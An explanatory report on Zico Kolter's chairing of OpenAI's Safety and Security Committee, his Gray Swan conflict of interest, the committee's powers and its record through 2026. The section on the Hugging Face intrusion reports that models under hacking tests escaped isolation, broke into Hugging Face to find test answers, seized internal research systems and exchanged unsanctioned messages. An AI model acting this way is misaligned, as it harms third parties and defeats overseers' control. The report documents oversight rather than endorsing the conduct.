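Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that oversees safety and can halt a model's release. He is also a founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, which sells safety testing to OpenAI. Gray Swan named OpenAI as a user of its platform in May 2026, and according to the OpenAI Foundation, he still chaired the committee in September 2026.

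It is fairly certain that Gray Swan has worked for OpenAI. Link counts 11 recent system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) that cite Gray Swan, including some from OpenAI. Madrona lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind among the companies that have deployed Gray Swan's products. Gray Swan and its investor benefit from advertising such customers, but OpenAI could easily contradict a false claim.

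Kolter's overlapping roles could distort decisions. OpenAI's staff might favour Gray Swan as a supplier because its founder oversees their work. Gray Swan might hesitate to publish a damaging result about OpenAI because Kolter, its chief scientist, sits on OpenAI's board. His committee may also have to judge a model partly on evidence from his own company. And because Gray Swan tests models for OpenAI's competitors, he could learn about their weaknesses while serving as an OpenAI director.

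When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment on 8 August 2024, it disclosed the Gray Swan post but described him only as the start-up's chief technical advisor, not as a co-founder, and did not say whether OpenAI was a customer. In their announcements, neither company has disclosed the value of the contracts, the size of Kolter's stake or whether he withdraws from decisions involving Gray Swan, and neither has included any comment from him on the issue. OpenAI may well have unpublished rules for this.

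Hendrycks faced a similar question that summer and gave up his shares. The lobbying arm of his Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Fortune (2024) reported critics' argument that the bill would require companies to use auditing tools like those Gray Swan might sell. Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor, but it announced on 25 July that Hendrycks would sell or give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid advisor. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to him, values the shares at about $20 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

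Two weeks after that statement, Kolter joined OpenAI's board. His conflict of interest is more direct than Hendrycks's because OpenAI already uses Gray Swan's products. Hendrycks stood to gain only if the bill passed and Gray Swan then entered a market it said it would stay out of. By the standard the company applied to Hendrycks, Kolter would have to divest as well.

There is a reasonable case for a less drastic remedy. Kolter's expertise in attacking and defending models is much of why he is useful to both organizations, and boards commonly handle a director's outside interests through disclosure and recusal. Gray Swan's work for several of OpenAI's rivals also suggests it did not win its customers through his board seat alone, though Madrona mentions the seat twice in explaining its investment. But these measures reassure outsiders only if they can see the terms, which OpenAI's and Gray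 Swan's announcements do not include.

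## The OpenAI board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board on 8 August 2024 and put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which it had set up that May. OpenAI called him "an invaluable technical director for our governance" and cited his research on robustness and on automated ways to test models, including the 2023 study of chatbot safeguards. According to O'Brien, Kolter was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend its launch party at an AI conference in 2015.

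People who follow AI safety were less sure what to expect. One commentator had heard good things about Kolter's views on adversarial robustness but could find no public statement from him on extreme risks, and noted that Kolter had not signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The missing signature is weak evidence of his beliefs, but outsiders had little evidence of how he would treat a model whose worst dangers were still hypothetical.

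At first the committee's job was to make recommendations, and its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. This changed in September 2024, when the board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September, Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee. By November 2025 the committee had four members, all OpenAI directors, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

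### Who decides on a release

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, both describe how it divides responsibility. Under the April 2025 version, a release decision goes roughly like this:

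1. Staff test the model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research itself. A model has "high" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "critical" capability if it could open up new ones.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, judges which level the model has reached and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation.
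3. The chief executive, or a stand-in, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The SSC can intervene. It can ask for more information, require further safeguards, or delay or halt the release.

Suppose the tests show that a new model is very good at hacking. The advisory group recommends extra monitoring, Altman accepts, and the model now meets every requirement in the framework. The SSC can still hold it back if, for instance, it doubts that the monitoring will work.

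The Preparedness Framework is company policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and it risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks that document. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer framework mostly covers models released to the public and makes outside testing optional, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the coalition is right, OpenAI relies on its own people to enforce much of what it has promised, and the SSC is the only part of that system outside management.

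### The California and Delaware agreements

The committee's powers gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares and has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to review the change, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

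Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

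The memorandum names Kolter as chair and requires the chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against returns to shareholders, whereas the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. Delaying a model can cost the company a lot of money, so a chair with both sets of duties would face a conflict in the cases that matter most. Kolter is instead a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can attend every meeting of the board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

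Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The memorandum's wording supports him, in that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The agreements did make those powers harder to weaken quietly, because the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to them. But it does not need consent for the change. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

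Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board, so every other member of the committee served on both boards.

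Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, has followed the arrangement from the start. He has been at odds with OpenAI, which subpoenaed him while defending itself against a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk. But in November 2025 he called Kolter "a good choice" and said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments might prove a big deal or "just be the words on paper". Ten months later, Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's assessment. They had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and they doubted that a committee of part-time directors could oversee it alone.

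They also pointed out that OpenAI has published neither the approval contract nor the September 2024 resolution. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security", or whether the SSC must approve every major release or only has the right to object.

If the committee blocked an important product, it could meet the kind of resistance OpenAI's board faced after firing Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to fire him, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

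### Kolter on the risks and the committee's record

Kolter described his remit to O'Brien in broad terms. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said. His examples included an AI agent that reads malicious text on the internet and leaks private data, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and users who get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He also mentioned chatbots' effect on mental health. A California couple had sued OpenAI that year over the death of their teenage son, who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

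In most of these examples, the danger starts with a malicious person, but in the 2026 incidents the models themselves searched for systems to break into. Kolter may have considered this possibility, since a news article quotes only part of an interview. He said that very few people, even in machine learning, had expected such an "explosion of risks".

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he had to answer under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay". He said its questions before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

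This testimony is the best evidence so far that the SSC uses its powers. But it comes from the committee's own chair, who did not name the models or say how long they were delayed or why. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. The testimony also came before the events of that summer, which were a much harder test.

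### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they found a way out. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and looked there for the answers to the test. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its models were responsible and announced this the next day.

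OpenAI (2026) gave the SSC three roles in the response:

- The committee would oversee the company's review of the incident.
- It would receive regular briefings on the new restrictions on research systems and what effect they were having.
- Once the review was complete, the company would discuss risks from increasingly capable models with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the commitment to SSC oversight to Fortune (2026), as executives at other AI companies were demanding more details.

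Management locked away the model chiefly responsible, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and arranged for two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour. It also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the pause had affected two weeks of training on models meant for release, and that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which did not attribute any of these measures to the SSC. The company promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run or approve a restart, but did not say whether the committee would have a part in either.

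It is also unclear what the committee knew beforehand. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed that models were exchanging messages and accessing the internet when they should not have been, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how extensive this activity was. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether anyone told the committee.

The power to halt releases would not have prevented any of this, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the damage happened during internal testing. The SSC's authority covers "model development and deployment", so it could in principle have demanded stricter isolation or monitoring for such tests. But overseeing day-to-day research takes more time and inside knowledge than reviewing finished models, so a lack of staff would hurt most there.

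### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for that level, though OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached it. On 18 August the company announced that it would update the framework, and it kept many Astra-related research projects paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, when it had still not published the update.

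OpenAI released Astra around the start of September. Management took all the measures that the company described publicly, such as isolated testing environments and closer monitoring. TechCrunch reported on 9 September that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra's, but did not report how the committee had used that power. This need not contradict the framework, under which the chief executive decides, because a committee that can block any release has the last word in practice. There were no written safeguards for critical models to check Astra against, so the committee's own judgement would have mattered more than usual, but its conclusions are not public.

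TechCrunch also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not responded when asked for his view of its approach to safety since they occurred. Сизов (2026) published a Ukrainian translation of the report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Kolter does not appear to have commented since. He may consider himself bound by the committee's confidentiality, but the May testimony shows that he can outline its work without revealing its deliberations.

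### Paul Christiano joins the committee

TechCrunch was reporting on Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself, in his government post, from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. It has published no comparable terms for Kolter and Gray Swan.

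Like Kolter, Christiano is only an observer on the company's board. His arrival appears to meet a deadline in the restructuring agreements. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current" director in addition to the chair. A strict reading could require someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Christiano was not, but he serves the same purpose.

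Christiano has been far more explicit than Kolter about extreme risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members took these issues.

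By November he was giving a higher estimate, but for a broader outcome than the one he had put at 4%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him putting a "maybe 20 percent" chance on misaligned AI disrupting his listeners' normal lives within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wilkins asks why someone who believes this would stay on OpenAI's board. Christiano's September statement at least partly answers this, and a committee that exists to stop dangerous releases is a reasonable place for someone with his views.

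It is unclear what part Kolter or the SSC played in choosing Christiano. The Foundation's announcement quotes Christiano and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, but not Kolter.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI said that it would not yet release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Scripps News reported that tests had revealed worrying autonomous behaviour and that OpenAI wanted stronger protections before release (*OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*, 2026).

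It is unclear whether the SSC was responsible for the delay. The committee has a new member and the power to require exactly this kind of delay, but OpenAI presented the decision as its own and had other reasons to be careful. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the delay within a wider push in the industry to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, outsiders might not be able to tell a delay it demanded from one that management chose. The two earlier delays became public only because Kolter had to testify.

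In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The evaluations may soon help outsiders judge OpenAI's models somewhat better, and could also give the SSC evidence that does not come from management.
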